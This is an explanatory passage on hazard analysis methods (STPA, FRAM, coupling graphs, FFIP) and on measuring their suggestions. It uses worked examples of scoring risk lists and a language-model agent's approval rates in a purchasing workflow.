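An analyst can always find more risks by listing more possibilities. Researchers therefore often score a list with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also penalises false alarms. Suppose an expert has divided some candidate risks into real and unreal ones. Let H be the number of real risks that the analyst lists and M the number the analyst misses. Let F be the number of false alarms and C the number of unreal risks that the analyst correctly leaves out. The score is then

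(HC − FM) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a list chosen at random. The next table compares two invented analysts who consider 200 candidate risks, of which the expert regards 40 as real.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Risks on the list | 40 | 100 |
| Real risks found | 24 | 32 |
| Real risks missed | 16 | 8 |
| False alarms | 16 | 68 |
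| Score | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The long list contains more of the real risks but scores lower, because most of its entries are false alarms. An owner might still prefer it if missing a risk could be disastrous and checking one takes little effort. The coefficient does not measure how much harm each risk could do.

The score's accuracy also depends on the expert's judgment. Dallat and colleagues had specialists recheck their participants' false alarms, and some turned out to be credible risks that the reference analysis may have missed. In the invented example, if the expert accepts 40 of the long list's false alarms as real, and none of them is on the short list, the long list's score rises to 0.65 and the short list's falls to 0.20.

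Even the number of hazards reported depends on how finely an analyst divides them. In the braking study, two of the 22 STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so 13 FMEA hazards matched only 11 STPA hazards. The list of matches therefore leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found, but the paper's diagram shows nine, apparently because the researchers subtracted 13 from 22. By splitting the two broad hazards, the STPA analyst could have reported 24 hazards without discovering anything new.

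### Coupling graphs, STPA and FRAM side by side

The table below describes the basic form of each approach. A basic coupling graph uses one number per link and a formula such as the noisy-OR.

| | Coupling graph | STPA | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the analyst needs | Agents, links and link strengths | Losses, hazards, and who controls what | Activities, what they depend on, and how they normally vary |
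| Main question | How far will an error spread? | When would a command, or the lack of one, be dangerous? | Which ordinary variations could cause harm together? |
| Result | A risk for each agent | Unsafe commands, their possible causes, and safety requirements | Harmful combinations, and ways to monitor or reduce variation |
| Delay | Absent unless the analyst adds it to the links | Prompts questions about late commands and feedback, but gives no safe limit | Includes the timing of each output, but gives no safe limit |
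| Feedback loops | Repeated calculation shows growth or decay | The diagram shows control loops but not whether they are stable | The analyst follows a loop through several situations in turn |
| Joint effects | Need a rule that considers several messages together | A command's context can include other agents' actions, but no step covers every combination | The analyst considers several variations together, but has to choose which |
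| Unrecorded links | Absent | The search for feedback reveals some | The search for the source of each input reveals some |
| Probability | A main result, if someone has measured the strengths | None | None |

Most of the entries for coupling graphs describe limits of the rule usually applied to the graph, rather than of the graph itself. However, no rule can make up for an arrow missing from the graph. The weaknesses of STPA and FRAM are mainly in the analysis.

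### Measuring what a hazard analysis suggests

The three approaches complement each other. An analyst can use STPA or FRAM to choose which loops and combinations to study, then measure them with a simulation or an experiment. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, although they ran all three in parallel. Demmer and colleagues would begin with STPA, to prevent foreseeable hazards, and then use FRAM to plan for disruptions that nobody can prevent. Neither team tested whether the order matters.

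Some researchers merge the methods' diagrams. *STAMP goes EAST* adds a network of safety controls to EAST's task, social and information networks and applies the result to railway level crossings. An analyst could use such a model to see who needs a piece of information and who has the authority to act on it.

Engineers already simulate failures at the design stage using Functional Failure Identification and Propagation (FFIP). As Shefa and Topcu (2025) explain in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, the analyst gives each component several normal and faulty states, writes rules for how each function responds, and simulates the faults. Early versions followed faults only along connections in the design, while newer ones also include unplanned routes. In a power grid, for example, substations may be designed to work independently, but when one shuts down, its load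 shifts to its neighbours and can overload them. Analysts have to suspect such a route before they can simulate it, and a hazard analysis is a good way to identify possible routes.

In the purchasing company, the FRAM analysis suggested that a high forecast, a late log and a quick check could together cause a lost delivery. In that example, the Auditor always approves the 1,100-unit order after a quick check and always refuses it after a full one. A language-model agent is unlikely to be so consistent. Suppose repeated runs in a test copy show that the Auditor approves the order after 90% of quick checks and 10% of full ones.

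The analyst also needs to know how often these situations occur. With the busy weeks described earlier, the high forecast and the late log coincide with a quick check in 2.85% of weeks and with a full check in 1.4%. The company would lose a delivery in 0.9 × 2.85% + 0.1 × 1.4% ≈ 2.7% of weeks, or about seven times in five years. If the Auditor always did a full check, this would fall to about 0.4%. The owner could weigh that benefit against missing the supplier's deadline more often. The analyst found the combination using FRAM, but the owner could not have made this comparison without the measurements.

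STPA scenarios about delay require different measurements. If a scenario involves an old stock report, the analyst should measure how old the report usually is and how strongly the Buyer reacts to it. The owner can then set a maximum age for the report, such as one week for a Buyer that corrects 80% of the gap, instead of just requiring it to be timely.

A developer could measure the loop in which the agent uses its own earlier code as a guide, which Carlucci and colleagues did not do. In a test copy of the code, the developer could plant a harmless habit, such as an unusual way of naming files, in 10% of the examples, then let the agent complete many tasks and count how often the habit appears in its new work. If it appears in more than 10%, the loop is amplifying the habit, and if it appears in less, the habit is fading. The developer should repeat the test with different starting shares,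 because the agent might ignore a rare habit but copy a common one.

Experiments would be too short to measure the gradual drift, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking figures such as how long it takes to act on an alert, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions to the rules are in force and for how long. A developer would have to look at these figures together, since each might worsen only slightly while the combined protection falls a lot. The researchers propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details could expose security weaknesses.

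Measurements can also show that the hazard analysis was wrong. *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model* (2022) compared a FRAM model's predictions about overtaking on the road with results from a driving simulator. The model had only limited success and would have needed changes to apply to different conditions. The paper concludes that such tests are better for calibrating a FRAM model than for proving it valid.
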